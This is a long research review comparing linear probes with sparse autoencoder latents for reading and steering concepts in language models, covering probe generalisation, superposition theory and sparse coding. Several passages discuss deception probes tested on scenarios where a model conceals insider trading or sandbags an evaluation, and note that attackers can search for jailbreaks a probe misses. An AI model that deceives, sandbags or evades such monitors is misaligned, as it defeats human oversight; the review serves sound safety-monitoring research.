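Two of the latents described earlier seemed to score well because of accidental cues: question marks in Smith and colleagues' harmless prompts, and full stops in Kantamneni and colleagues' chatbot-written texts. Researchers found both cues because they could look up the passages on which the latents fired. A linear probe trained on the same prompts can use the same cues, spread over thousands of weights, and doing so will raise its AUC on similar prompts. Some of a probe's advantage over a latent on familiar data may therefore come from such cues. Researchers usually check for this by testing the probe on data where the cues are absent or paired with the opposite label.

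### How far safety probes fall on new data

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained five probes for each of three concepts on Llama 3.1 8B. They combined logistic regression and the difference in class means with several ways of pooling tokens. The table gives the best AUC among the five.

| Concept | Data like the training data | New data |
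|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.00 | 0.99 (AI Liar), 0.71 (Roleplaying) |
| High stakes | 0.996 | 0.774 (real conversations) |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 0.879 (arithmetic) |

The high-stakes probes were meant to detect requests with serious real-world consequences. They were trained on single messages written by a language model and then tested on real conversations with several turns, where all five lost between 0.20 and 0.28 AUC.

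The two deception tests suggest that the size of the drop depends on the test's format. In both the training pairs and AI Liar, the answers within a pair are identical and only the instruction to be honest or deceptive differs. In Roleplaying, the answers differ, so a probe that has learned to detect the effect of an instruction has little to detect.

Bajwa and Poesio suspect that the model's size is the cause, because earlier studies with 70B models reached about 0.96 on both Roleplaying and the real conversations. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because one of those studies ran the same high-stakes probe on models of different sizes, and the probe's AUC rose only from 0.887 at 8B to 0.916 at 70B. Bajwa and Poesio also used a subsample of that study's training data and left out the template tokens around each message, which may have contributed.

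The sycophancy probes may score well partly by detecting agreement rather than sycophancy. A sycophantic reply agrees with a user's false claim, but 29% of the negative training examples agree with a true one. A probe that detected only agreement would rank every sycophantic reply above the other 71% of negatives and tie it with the 29%, for an AUC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 ≈ 0.86. If the arithmetic test has a similar mix, such a probe would score almost as high there as the best probe, which reached 0.879. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not check whether their probes rely on agreement.

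In a larger test, probes also did substantially worse on collections of prompts they were not trained on. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, trained probes for unsafe prompts on nine models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, using seven public collections of prompts. The best single-layer probes had an average AUC of 0.941 on test prompts from the same collections. When Sim and Park trained on six collections and tested on the seventh, holding out each in turn, the average fell to 0.842, and to about 0.75 on the two hardest collections.

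Class means separated the classes less sharply but degraded less. A method that combined logistic regression scores from every layer fell from 0.954 to 0.889, while one that combined difference-in-means scores fell only from 0.911 to 0.889. Sim and Park also measured the gap between the class averages, divided by the spread within each class. On the three hardest collections, this ratio shrank from 2.80 in training to 0.85 on the held-out prompts for logistic regression, and from 1.06 to 0.95 for the difference in means. One would expect this of filters and patterns, because training fits a filter to cancel the other variation in the training data, and the cancellation fails when something different varies.

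A probe that fails on new data may have learned the wrong direction. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe for Llama 3.1 8B on the Roleplaying dataset and tested it on three others. Two come from a scenario in which the model conceals insider trading, and the probe's AUC on them was 0.874 and 0.706. In the third, the model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation (sandbagging), and the AUC was 0.606.

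They then described the activations by their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the training activations vary most. Probes trained on each new dataset using the top 100 components reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.95, so the activations contained the information. Next, they searched for the components that helped a Roleplaying probe transfer, using labels from the new datasets to choose the components but not to set the weights. Using only 8 to 15 components raised the probe's AUC to about 0.93 on the harder insider trading dataset and 0.83 on sandbagging.

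The original probe gave its largest weights to components other than these. A version restricted to its most heavily weighted components transferred no better than the full probe. Many of those components seemed to track surface features of the role-play stories.

Yoo and Skapars also tried to find the useful components without labels from the new datasets. A language model described each component from its most extreme examples and rated how well it should generalise. Probes on the 19 top-rated components recovered 78% of the possible improvement on the harder insider trading dataset but only 25% on sandbagging. This supports the idea behind sparse autoencoders that meaningful units help a probe generalise, although the units here are principal components rather than latents. But the study covers one model and one training set, and Yoo and Skapars did not edit the components to test whether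 the model uses them.

### Probes and latents as steering vectors

Even on new data, classification tests can only show what the activations contain. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The difference in class means was among the best detectors. Prompting steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either detection or steering.

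*AxBench* steers one concept at a time, so it can't show whether changing one concept disturbs others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, designed an experiment to measure this. They generated sentences from a grammar, so they knew the correct label of every sentence for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive),
- tense (present or past),
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative), and
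- domain (news, science, fantasy or other).

They used about 382,000 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. By repeating some training sentences more often, they controlled how strongly two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, were correlated. They trained probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, and also tested public autoencoders.

Mueller and colleagues measured identification by correlating each concept value with its best-matching latent, or with the output of a probe for that value, and averaging the results. Probes scored highest, usually by a wide margin, when the correlation between the concepts was 0.9 or lower. Their scores were steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined, which is consistent with the probes relying increasingly on the wrong concept. Autoencoders trained on the differences between pairs of sentences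 scored lower, but their scores stayed steady even when the concepts had a correlation of 1.

Most latents helped to predict only one of the four concepts. But each concept was spread over many latents, and an SAE probe generally needed about ten of them before its accuracy levelled off. This direct evidence of splitting is consistent with the earlier gap between single-latent probes and SAE probes that use a handful of latents.

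Since the latents were selective, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering with one would leave the other concepts alone, and that any failure would be a failure to move the target. They set the best latent for each concept value to five times its maximum training activation, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how much every concept changed. The target moved as intended, but so did many unrelated concepts. They scored each latent by

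selectivity = change in the target / sum of the changes in unrelated concept values.

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the autoencoder. Each target has seven to nine unrelated values, so a selectivity of 0.25 means that each unrelated value moved, on average, about half as much as the target.

Each latent disturbs other concepts when steered by itself, even though its activations track only one concept. Interactions between latents don't explain this, because when Mueller and colleagues steered with two latents at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of at least 0.98).

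The experiment is better evidence that the disturbance exists than of how large it is. Steering at five times the maximum pushes activations far outside their normal range, where the last-layer probes may themselves respond to the wrong concept. The sentences are artificial and cover only four concepts. Mueller and colleagues steered only with latents, so the experiment doesn't show whether probe directions would have been more selective.

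Bajwa and Poesio steered with probe directions and found that the best detector was often not the best steering vector. On the real high-stakes conversations, logistic regression had a slightly higher AUC than the difference in means (0.774 versus 0.737). They scaled both vectors so that adding either one once moved the average low-stakes activation to the high-stakes average. They then asked the model whether a low-stakes conversation was high-stakes, and measured how much steering closed the normal gap between its answers for low-stakes and high-stakes conversations. At twice that strength, the difference in means closed 134% of the gap and logistic regression closed only 32%.

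The directions ranked in the same order for deception, but for sycophancy an attention probe's direction steered best. The results also depend on the outcome measured. Steering with the difference in means changed the model's answers about high-stakes conversations but barely changed the text it wrote when continuing them. A language model rated how strongly that text showed the behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10, and the score rose only from 1.7 to 2.4.

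### When an intervention succeeds

Even if adding a direction changes the output exactly as expected, the model may not normally use that direction. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that several distinct features can influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the real mechanism.

A direction can even pass every test described so far without being the one the model uses. Consider an activation with three numbers,

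h = (c, c, 0),

where c is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The model's later layers refuse a request in proportion to the first number plus the third. They ignore the second number, and the third is always zero in normal operation. The model therefore uses only the direction (1, 0, 0). Now take v = (0, 1, 1), which is perpendicular to it:

- Reading along v gives c, so the AUC is 1.
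- Adding v to the activation of a harmless prompt raises refusal from 0 to 1, as much as adding (1, 0, 0) would.
- Removing v from the activation of a harmful prompt leaves (1, 0.5, −0.5), so refusal falls from 1 to 0.5.

The detection result comes entirely from the second number, which the model does not use, and the steering result comes entirely from the third, which the model never sets. Removal appears to work because it pushes the third number to −0.5. A researcher who ran all three tests would have good reason to conclude, mistakenly, that v is the refusal direction.

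A researcher can find the mistake by comparing the edited activations with ordinary ones. The third number is zero on every real prompt, but it becomes 1 after adding v and −0.5 after removing it. Splitting v into its parts also reveals the mistake, because the part that detects harmfulness has no effect on refusal, while the other part changes refusal but detects nothing. Neither check is as simple in a real model with thousands of dimensions, since nobody knows in advance how to split a direction. But a researcher can at least keep the edits within the range of values the model produces on real text.

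## When neither method recovers the concept

A probe and a latent both read an activation along a single direction. If no single direction reliably indicates a concept, both can miss it even though the model represents and uses it.

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims within the common view that models represent concepts linearly. Linear representation means an activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one per concept. Linear accessibility means a linear rule can recover each concept's strength from the activation. A model can have linear representation without linear accessibility.

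### A straight boundary that bends

Write the activation as

y = Wz,

where y is the activation (h in earlier sections), z lists the true strength of every concept, and each column of W is one concept's direction. Here z stands for the concepts themselves, not for the latents of an autoencoder. Under superposition z has more entries than y, so many different z give the same y. To recover the right one, a method has to assume sparsity, meaning that only a few concepts are active at once.

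Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, illustrate the problem with three concepts in a plane. To draw a version of it, start three arrows at the centre of a page, 120 degrees apart. Arrow 1 points right and has length 2. Arrow 2 points to the upper left and arrow 3 to the lower left, both with length 1:

a₁ = (2, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

At most two concepts are active at a time, with strengths between 0 and 1, and we want to know whether concept 1's strength, z₁, is above 0.5. In the space of concept strengths, the boundary is the flat surface z₁ = 0.5. In the two-dimensional plot, the boundary starts at (1, 0) and runs to the upper left when concept 2 is also active and to the lower left when concept 3 is. These two lines form a ">" shape, which no straight line can match.

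Suppose the training data pairs concept 1 with 2, and 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. A probe that flags an activation when y₁ + 0.58y₂ > 1 classifies all of this data correctly. In terms of the concepts, its score is 2z₁ − z₃. When concepts 1 and 3 occur together, the probe therefore flags concept 1 only if z₁ is above 0.5 + z₃/2, so it raises no false alarms but misses some positives. If all strengths are equally likely, it misses half of the positives and its accuracy falls to 75%.

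For example, the strengths (0.7, 0, 0.8) give the activation (1, −0.69). The probe's score is 0.6, so it misses concept 1. But the activation lies between arrows 1 and 3, so if at most two concepts are active, they must be 1 and 3, and solving two equations gives their strengths, 0.7 and 0.8. This procedure is nonlinear because its first step is to identify the active concepts. It also depends on sparsity, because the strengths (0.8, 0.2, 1), with all three concepts active, give the same activation.

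### How many dimensions each method needs

If a probe reads concept i along a vector bᵢ, its score is

bᵢ·y = Σⱼ zⱼ (bᵢ·aⱼ).

Like the filter in the earlier two-dimensional example, bᵢ must be nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' directions, which need not be perpendicular to each other. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which every concept is readable even though its probe vector is almost perpendicular to the concept's direction. This requires long vectors, because if all the vectors have a length close to 1, a concept's probe vector must point in nearly the same direction as the concept.

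Suppose there are m concepts and a method has to work for every combination of up to k of them. The number of dimensions it needs grows as follows:

- Sparse recovery, which can be nonlinear: k·ln(m/k).
- Linear reading: at least (k²/ln k)·ln(m/k).

The first formula is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. The second comes from Garg and colleagues, who also prove that on the order of k²·ln m dimensions are enough. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that sparse recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear reading about 20,000. A typical model with 4,096 dimensions has enough for sparse recovery but far too few for linear reading.

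These figures are rough because both formulas omit constants. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, sparse recovery began to work at about twice the first formula, which would mean about 1,840 dimensions here. The linear figure is less certain. The construction in Garg and colleagues' proof would need about 2.2 million dimensions to keep errors below 0.5, which is more than one per concept. Their lower bound for reading strengths applies only if the permitted error is above √5·k^1.5/√m. That threshold is 2.2 here and strengths are at most 1, so the bound doesn't apply. They state a companion result for detecting whether a concept is present, which has the same formula and does cover this case.

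The companion result still holds if the reader adds a constant and applies a function such as ReLU. A latent in a ReLU autoencoder therefore faces the same limit as a probe. (TopK compares latents with one another, so the result does not strictly cover it.)

### Where the autoencoder goes wrong

Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated artificial activations, so they knew every concept and its direction. They used 50 to 10,000 concepts with random directions, and usually 10 were active at once. The task was to tell whether the first concept's value was above 0.5. In training, this concept appeared only with others from the first half of the list, and in the out-of-distribution test it appeared only with those from the second half.

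They compared a linear probe, several kinds of sparse autoencoder and FISTA, an algorithm that searches for a sparse explanation of each activation separately. Given a dictionary W, FISTA looks for the values h that minimise

½‖y − Wh‖² + λ Σᵢ|hᵢ|.

FISTA starts with all values at zero. In each round it adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error, then moves each one towards zero by a fixed amount. An autoencoder's encoder computes every latent in one pass, so overlapping latents can both fire, as the theft and gardening latents did under ReLU in the first toy model. FISTA can correct this in later rounds, because once one value accounts for part of the activation, less remains for the others.

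The team ran FISTA with three dictionaries: the autoencoder's, one learned by alternating between FISTA and updates to the directions, and the true one. To score recovery, they matched each concept with one latent and averaged the correlations across these pairs, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery.

| Dictionary | Method for computing the values | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder's | Autoencoder's encoder | about 0.15–0.4 |
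| Autoencoder's | FISTA | about 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned with FISTA | FISTA | about 0.75–0.95, lower with thousands of concepts |
| True | FISTA | at least 0.95 |

FISTA worked with the true dictionary but failed with the autoencoder's, so the problem must be the autoencoder's dictionary. Replacing only the encoder hardly helped. The learned directions had the right length but pointed the wrong way. With 5,000 concepts, their cosine similarity with the true directions was only about 0.2 to 0.35.

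A better dictionary alone might not be enough, because the encoder has problems too. In one experiment with 100 concepts, the TopK autoencoder's directions were nearly right (cosine 0.93), and FISTA reached a correlation of about 0.87 using them. In another 100-concept experiment, the TopK encoder's own values reached only 0.35 to 0.45. If the two experiments are comparable, the encoder was the weaker part of the autoencoder. In a three-concept example, an encoder with an extra layer recovered familiar combinations almost perfectly but misidentified the new combination as familiar ones.

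Better recovery also improved classification. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, a classifier using the values from FISTA with its learned dictionary correctly classified 88% of the new combinations, compared with 68% for the linear probe. The autoencoders did worse than the probe even with 100,000 training activations. FISTA with the true dictionary stayed at about 97% regardless of the number of concepts. But with thousands of concepts, FISTA could no longer learn a good dictionary itself, and its learned version did worse than the probe. At that scale, none of the methods that learned a dictionary recovered the concepts.

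### Results on language models

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only compare classification accuracy. They used eight text datasets, on topics such as professions and product reviews, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Mean accuracy | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| Classifier on autoencoder latents | 92.21% | 94.63% |
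| Classifier on FISTA values, learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, FISTA beat the autoencoder on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. It beat the probe on six, never by more than 0.4 points. On Pythia, its lead of 0.17 points is about as large as the variation between runs. The team also trained on only 50,000 tokens, very few for an autoencoder. FISTA needs far more computation, since it runs 200 iterations per activation.

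These results show that sparse coding is practical on real activations, but they don't test the main claim. The test texts resemble the training texts, and no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text. The linear probes' high accuracy also suggests that these particular concepts are linearly readable.

Other evidence about learning dictionaries at scale is more encouraging. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn a text into a single vector. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. This stability would be surprising if the directions were arbitrary, but latents can also match because two autoencoders made the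 same mistake.

Peng and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that a dictionary too small for all the concepts recovers the most common ones first. In the simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, almost all concepts were equally common, which may have made learning harder than it is on real text. But the theory also implies that the dictionary recovers rare concepts last, which fits the earlier point that rare concepts may not have a latent at all.

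### Worst cases and typical cases

Probes often work much better than the figure of 20,000 dimensions suggests. Smith and colleagues' probe for harmful requests, for instance, was almost perfect in a model with about 3,500 dimensions. One reason is that the k² formula is a worst-case guarantee that covers every combination of concepts, including those whose interference all pushes the score in the same direction.

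Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, studies typical cases instead. He assumes that the concepts' directions are random and that the set of active concepts doesn't depend on them. Two random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, sometimes positively and sometimes negatively. The overlaps of k active concepts partly cancel, so their sum is about √(k/d) instead of k/√d. Keeping it small takes a number of dimensions proportional to k rather than k². Without noise, all m readings are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

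d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ).

For a million concepts with 100 active, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this formula gives about 15,300 dimensions, which is close to the worst-case figure because the formula includes its constants. With 4,096 dimensions, it guarantees correct readings for up to 26 active concepts.

But this guarantee covers all million concepts at once, while a probe reads only one. With 100 concepts active at strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the interference in a single reading has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096) ≈ 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 is then 3.2 standard deviations away, so the probe is wrong about once in 1,500 readings. Across all million concepts, the same error rate gives about 700 false alarms, compared with 100 concepts actually present. A probe can therefore be very accurate in a model where reading every concept linearly fails, which is the harder problem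 a dictionary has to solve.

The ratio of active concepts to dimensions matters a great deal. The simulation with 47 dimensions and 10 active concepts had a ratio nearly nine times that of the example with 4,096 dimensions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues chose numbers of dimensions close to the minimum for sparse recovery, where linear reading is hard even for typical combinations. Nobody knows how many concepts are active at once in a real model, so it is unclear which case is closer to real models.

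Real directions are also unlikely to be random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions. The overlap helps when both are present but could cause a linear reader to make errors on "Christmas in July". He calls the connection between his results and real language models speculative. The typical-case guarantee is also weak protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker can try many prompts until one contains a combination that the probe misclassifies.

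*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines a concept as being in non-linear superposition if some reader can recover it to a set accuracy but no linear reader can. To test whether a concept's boundary is bent in this way, researchers can train one linear probe and one small neural network on all the datasets together, then compare them on held-out examples. A clear advantage for the network would suggest that the boundary is bent. Training a separate probe on each dataset doesn't test this. In the three-concept drawing, a probe retrained on concepts 1 and 3 would be perfect on that pair, even though no single probe works for both pairs that include concept 1. Yoo and Skapars' retrained deception probes could therefore have succeeded even if the boundary is bent.

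## What a gap shows about the model's representation

When a probe detects a concept much better than any latent does, the cause may lie in the dictionary or in the model. The usual reasoning runs as follows, with C for the concept and "unit" for a direction that the model itself devotes to a single concept:

1. A linear probe reads C well from the model's activations.
2. No latent in the dictionary reads C well.
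3. A dictionary of the model's own units would contain a unit for every concept the model represents.

Therefore, either the model has no unit for C or the dictionary missed it.

This conclusion is hard to dispute, but it leaves open which of the two is true. Researchers usually want to draw a stronger conclusion, which requires an assumption that can fail. To blame the dictionary, they have to assume that a good probe score shows that the model has a unit for C. To conclude that the model does not represent C, they have to assume that every represented concept has its own unit.

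### What a good probe score shows

A linear probe can read a concept from a model that has no unit for it. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) contrasts two kinds of network in which a probe can read the factors behind the data. In one kind, the activations vary mainly along a few directions that correspond to these factors. In the other, the network computes many nonlinear combinations of its input, from which a linear probe can extract the factors along with many other things. The probed factors accounted for at most about half of the variance they could have accounted for if they were linearly encoded. Within one model family, the factors were easier to read from larger encoders but accounted for a smaller share of the variance.

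The paper also simulated a network trained to output the factors. The network organised its activations around them only when training penalised the weights of the final readout. Reading a faint signal requires large weights, so the penalty increased the training loss for faint encodings. Without the penalty, the network output the factors equally well, but its activations still had substantial variance unrelated to them.

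Since an autoencoder may leave out a faint concept that a probe can still read, a gap may show only that the concept is faint. (The paper notes that its own variance-based measures underrate rarely active concepts, which a sparse dictionary detects better.)

A perfect probe for a concept doesn't show that the layer has a separate unit for that concept. Suppose a layer has ten perpendicular directions, one for each of ten topics, and every prompt has exactly one topic. A probe can separate any group of topics from the rest by giving the topics in the group a weight of 1 and the others 0. There are 1,022 such groups, including "weapons, poisons, fraud, hacking and stalking", which people would call harmful, and "weapons, gardening and tax". A probe can identify both groups perfectly, even though the layer's only units are the ten topic directions.

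### What a poor latent score shows

A search can miss a good latent because it looks at the wrong layer. Kantamneni and colleagues used one layer for all their tasks, the one where ordinary probes did best on average. A reader commenting on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected that some concepts may have clear latents only at other layers. A linear probe can partly make up for a poor layer by combining many weakly related features, but an SAE probe on a few latents cannot. Someone replied to the comment, agreeing that this favours probes somewhat but expecting the effect to be small.

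The labels can also be at fault. Kantamneni and colleagues used CoLA, a dataset of English sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. In a dictionary of a million latents, they found one that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, but its AUC on CoLA was only 0.76. Many of the sentences where the latent and the labels disagreed turned out to be ungrammatical, such as "He will can go", which CoLA labels grammatical.

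The team then asked three language models to judge 1,000 random sentences and took the majority vote, which differed from the CoLA labels on 25% of them. They trained three classifiers on the original labels: logistic regression on the activations, an SAE probe with 128 latents, and a classifier using only the grammar latent. On held-out sentences, the three classifiers and the original labels all matched the vote about equally often. But on the sentences where the vote and the labels differed, the single latent did best, followed by the SAE probe, and logistic regression did much worse.

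Part of this advantage is automatic, because the vote contradicts the label on every disputed sentence. A classifier that reproduces the labels perfectly therefore disagrees with the vote on all of them. But the latent can't just be a noisier classifier, because overall it matched the vote as often as logistic regression did. The invented numbers below show how this pattern affects the scores when a quarter of the labels are disputed.

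| | Matches vote, disputed | Matches vote, undisputed | Matches vote, all | Matches original labels, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 30% | 90% | 75% | 85% |
| Single latent | 60% | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| Original labels | 0% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

The probe and the latent are equally accurate when scored against the vote, but the latent scores 15 points lower against the original labels. If the latent matched the vote on 85% of undisputed sentences, it would classify grammaticality more accurately than the probe and still score 11 points lower against the original labels.

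The language models' vote is an imperfect standard too. Native speakers disagreed with only 13% of the CoLA labels they checked, so the language models may have marked too many sentences as ungrammatical. Their judgements may also resemble those of the model under study, which would favour the latent. The latent also wasn't needed to find the labelling errors. Logistic regression flagged sentences labelled grammatical too, such as "Susan hopes herself to sleep", and most of those it flagged with the highest confidence were ungrammatical.

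Labels for harmful intent are probably at least as debatable, but disputed labels seem to explain little of the gap in Smith and colleagues' experiment. They point out that if the concept were simply fuzzy and depended on the values of whoever labels the prompts, it would be surprising for linear probes to generalise so well.

### Does every concept have its own unit?

Suppose an autoencoder exactly recovers all ten directions in the layer with ten topics, with no reconstruction error and a clear meaning for every latent. Each of the five harmful topics makes up a fifth of the harmful prompts, so the latent for each one fires on a different fifth of those prompts and never on a harmless prompt.

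The weapons latent ranks 20% of the harmful prompts above all the harmless ones and ties with them at zero on the other 80%. Its AUC is therefore 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6, and so is that of each of the other four. An SAE probe improves by 0.1 with every harmful topic it adds:

| Latents used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The linear probe adds up the five directions, and its cosine with each is 1/√5, or about 0.45. The gap between the probe and the best latent is very large, at 0.4, even though the dictionary has no fault.

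Whether this model represents harmfulness depends on its later layers. They might add up the five values and make the model refuse when the total is high. In that case, the model treats the five topics as one category, even though this layer has no unit for it, and an autoencoder trained on a later layer might find a single latent for the total. Or each topic might trigger its own response, such as a legal warning for fraud and a safety warning for poisons. Then "harmful" is only our name for the group. The activations at this layer and all the scores in the table are the same in both cases.

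In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024), also the first author of the DeepMind post, challenges the general assumption. He considers the weak claim that models represent many things as directions well supported, but doubts the strong claim that they represent everything this way. He also doubts that each direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation. Expecting a readable latent for every concept requires both the strong claim and this further assumption.

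Concepts have no natural level of generality. "Dog" could be a single concept or a compound of all the breeds, and there is no rule for whether a model should have a direction for "dog", for "greyhound" or for both. It is at least as hard to say which directions a model should have for "harmful request".

A gap can also arise because models can combine concepts. Smith imagines a model that represents three colours and three shapes, which needs only six directions. A dictionary with too many latents may learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. If all nine combinations are equally common, the "red circle" latent fires on a third of the red shapes and has an AUC of 0.67 for "red". The model does represent red with its own direction here, but the dictionary misses it because it has too many latents.

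Smith argues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system can know something without storing it anywhere as a separate item. A chess program may move its knights correctly through a collection of circuits and heuristics, with no direction that encodes the rule. Similarly, a model could refuse harmful requests through many separate heuristics. Finding a unit for harmfulness would also leave the explanation incomplete, because something still has to compute when the unit should be active. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the strong hypothesis wrong.

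These arguments show that the assumption can fail, but not how often it does. For harmful intent, a probe that transfers almost perfectly to new datasets makes it less likely that the model relies on a loose collection of habits, because those habits would need to produce a common pattern in the activations.

The reader who objected to the use of a single layer also gave two reasons why even an ideal dictionary might lose to a linear probe. First, the model might not represent the concept linearly at any layer. The reader suggested, as a possible example, whether the second half of a prompt follows from the first. Second, the concept might split into more units than the SAE probe can use. Someone replying accepted that autoencoders may capture "the model's ontology and not the things we want", but said this would make them much less useful in practice. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that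 even the model's true units might help a probe only slightly. They suggest testing this on small models whose true features are known, such as ones trained on board games.

### Four explanations and what they predict

A gap can have at least four explanations, and each predicts different results in other tests.

| Explanation | More latents (larger k) | New data | Probe on the reconstruction ĥ | Steering |
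|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a unit for C and the dictionary missed it | Reaches the linear probe if several latents share the unit; stays below it if none contain it | Linear probe holds up, SAE probe drops | Loses accuracy if no latents contain the unit | The unit's direction changes C; single latents change it only partly or with side effects |
| C is a compound that the probe assembles | Climbs to the linear probe's level as parts are added | Both hold up on familiar parts and fail on new ones | No loss | Each latent changes only its own part |
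| The probe follows a correlate | One latent for the correlate may match the probe | Linear probe drops when the correlate disappears | Little loss if the dictionary contains the correlate | The probe's direction changes the correlate, not C |
| No single direction reads C reliably | Levels off below 1, as the linear probe does | Both drop on new combinations of concepts | No clear prediction | Can still work, because adding C does not require reading it |

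A missed unit and a compound can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the model does have a direction f for harmfulness, and a harmful prompt on topic i has the activation f + tᵢ. All these directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Suppose also that the dictionary has absorbed f completely, so it has no latent for harmfulness itself, only one for each harmful topic, with decoder direction (f + tᵢ)/√2. The AUC again rises from 0.6 with one latent to 1.0 with five, and the reconstruction is exact.

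The decoder directions would show the difference. Any two absorbing latents have a cosine of 0.5 because they share f, while the latents in the faultless dictionary have a cosine of 0.

Testing on a new kind of harmful request, such as forgery, would also help. In the model where the dictionary is faultless, forgery has its own direction, so a linear probe trained on the other five topics scores it 0, the same as a harmless prompt. In the model with f, the smallest weights that score all five training topics at 1 are 5/6 on f and 1/6 on each topic, so a forgery request scores 0.83 and passes a threshold of 0.5. An SAE probe on the five original latents misses forgery in both models, provided each latent fires only on its own topic. If a linear probe transfers to new kinds of harm and the SAE probe doesn't, the more likely explanation is that the dictionary missed a unit.

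### The published results

For harmful requests, the evidence suggests that the SAE's dictionary is faulty, but it doesn't show that the model has a unit for harmful intent. Smith and colleagues' SAE probes nearly matched the linear probe on familiar prompts once they used a handful of latents, which fits either a compound or a unit shared among latents. The linear probe's performance barely dropped on new prompts, so it can't have relied on a correlate that those prompts lacked.

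The probe on the reconstruction performed worse on new prompts. The dictionary must therefore have left out something useful, since a perfect one would have lost nothing. But the missing piece could be one part of a compound, or a correlate that the new prompts share, rather than a unit for harmful intent. Training on conversations improved the best single latent. This could be because the original dictionary had missed a unit, but it could also be because the new one gave a common compound its own latent, as in the example of coloured shapes. The team did not hold out whole kinds of harm, which would have been a better test.

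Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for the gap. The first is that harmful intent is not a simple combination of the model's concepts. They see only this one as a possible fundamental problem with autoencoders, because people want to detect concepts like harmful intent. Better training might fix missing directions and badly matched latents, and researchers could prune latents that represent accidental cues.

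Across Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, the AUC of SAE probes almost always rose with the number of latents, k. The rise was fairly smooth on most datasets, but on some the AUC jumped at a particular k. Since latents are added in order of mean difference, a late jump suggests that the ranking placed a good latent too low. A smooth rise is consistent with either a compound concept or a single concept spread over many latents, and the curves alone can't distinguish them.

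*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) examined a model of particle-detector data whose representation has 256 dimensions. A linear probe predicted errors in reconstructing a particle's direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the study's validation tests for these errors. The concept is probably a compound. Many things can presumably make a direction hard to reconstruct, so there's little reason to expect one latent to cover them all. The paper doesn't treat the two results as conflicting, because it uses the probe to measure how well the representation predicts a concept and the autoencoder to find separate features that people can interpret and test.

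Some deception probes are better explained as detecting something correlated with deception than as detecting deception itself. The probe that Yoo and Skapars trained on role-play did poorly on sandbagging, although a probe retrained on sandbagging did well on the same activations. It would therefore be a mistake to judge a "deception latent" by how well it matches the role-play probe.

So far, the best evidence that both methods can fail comes from simulations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that we shouldn't give up on sparse coding just because linear probes outperform autoencoders, since an autoencoder is only one way to do sparse coding. That is a fair reply to anyone who rejects sparse coding altogether, but no method in the researchers' simulations learned a good dictionary for thousands of concepts.

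### What researchers conclude from a gap

Nanda thinks the size of the gap matters. In an exchange that Marks copied into the comments on the DeepMind post, Nanda wrote that he would have been happy with SAE probes that did slightly worse than linear ones. He argued that a major gap "implies failure to find the right concepts", either because harmful intent isn't a true concept or because the autoencoders are bad. He counts both possibilities against autoencoders, since people need to detect harmful intent.

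The five-latent example shows that a large gap does not imply a bad dictionary, but Nanda's first possibility already covers that case. His argument therefore works as a claim about usefulness but is much weaker as a claim about the model. He was also pessimistic because other practical applications had failed, autoencoders had known defects such as absorption, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived.

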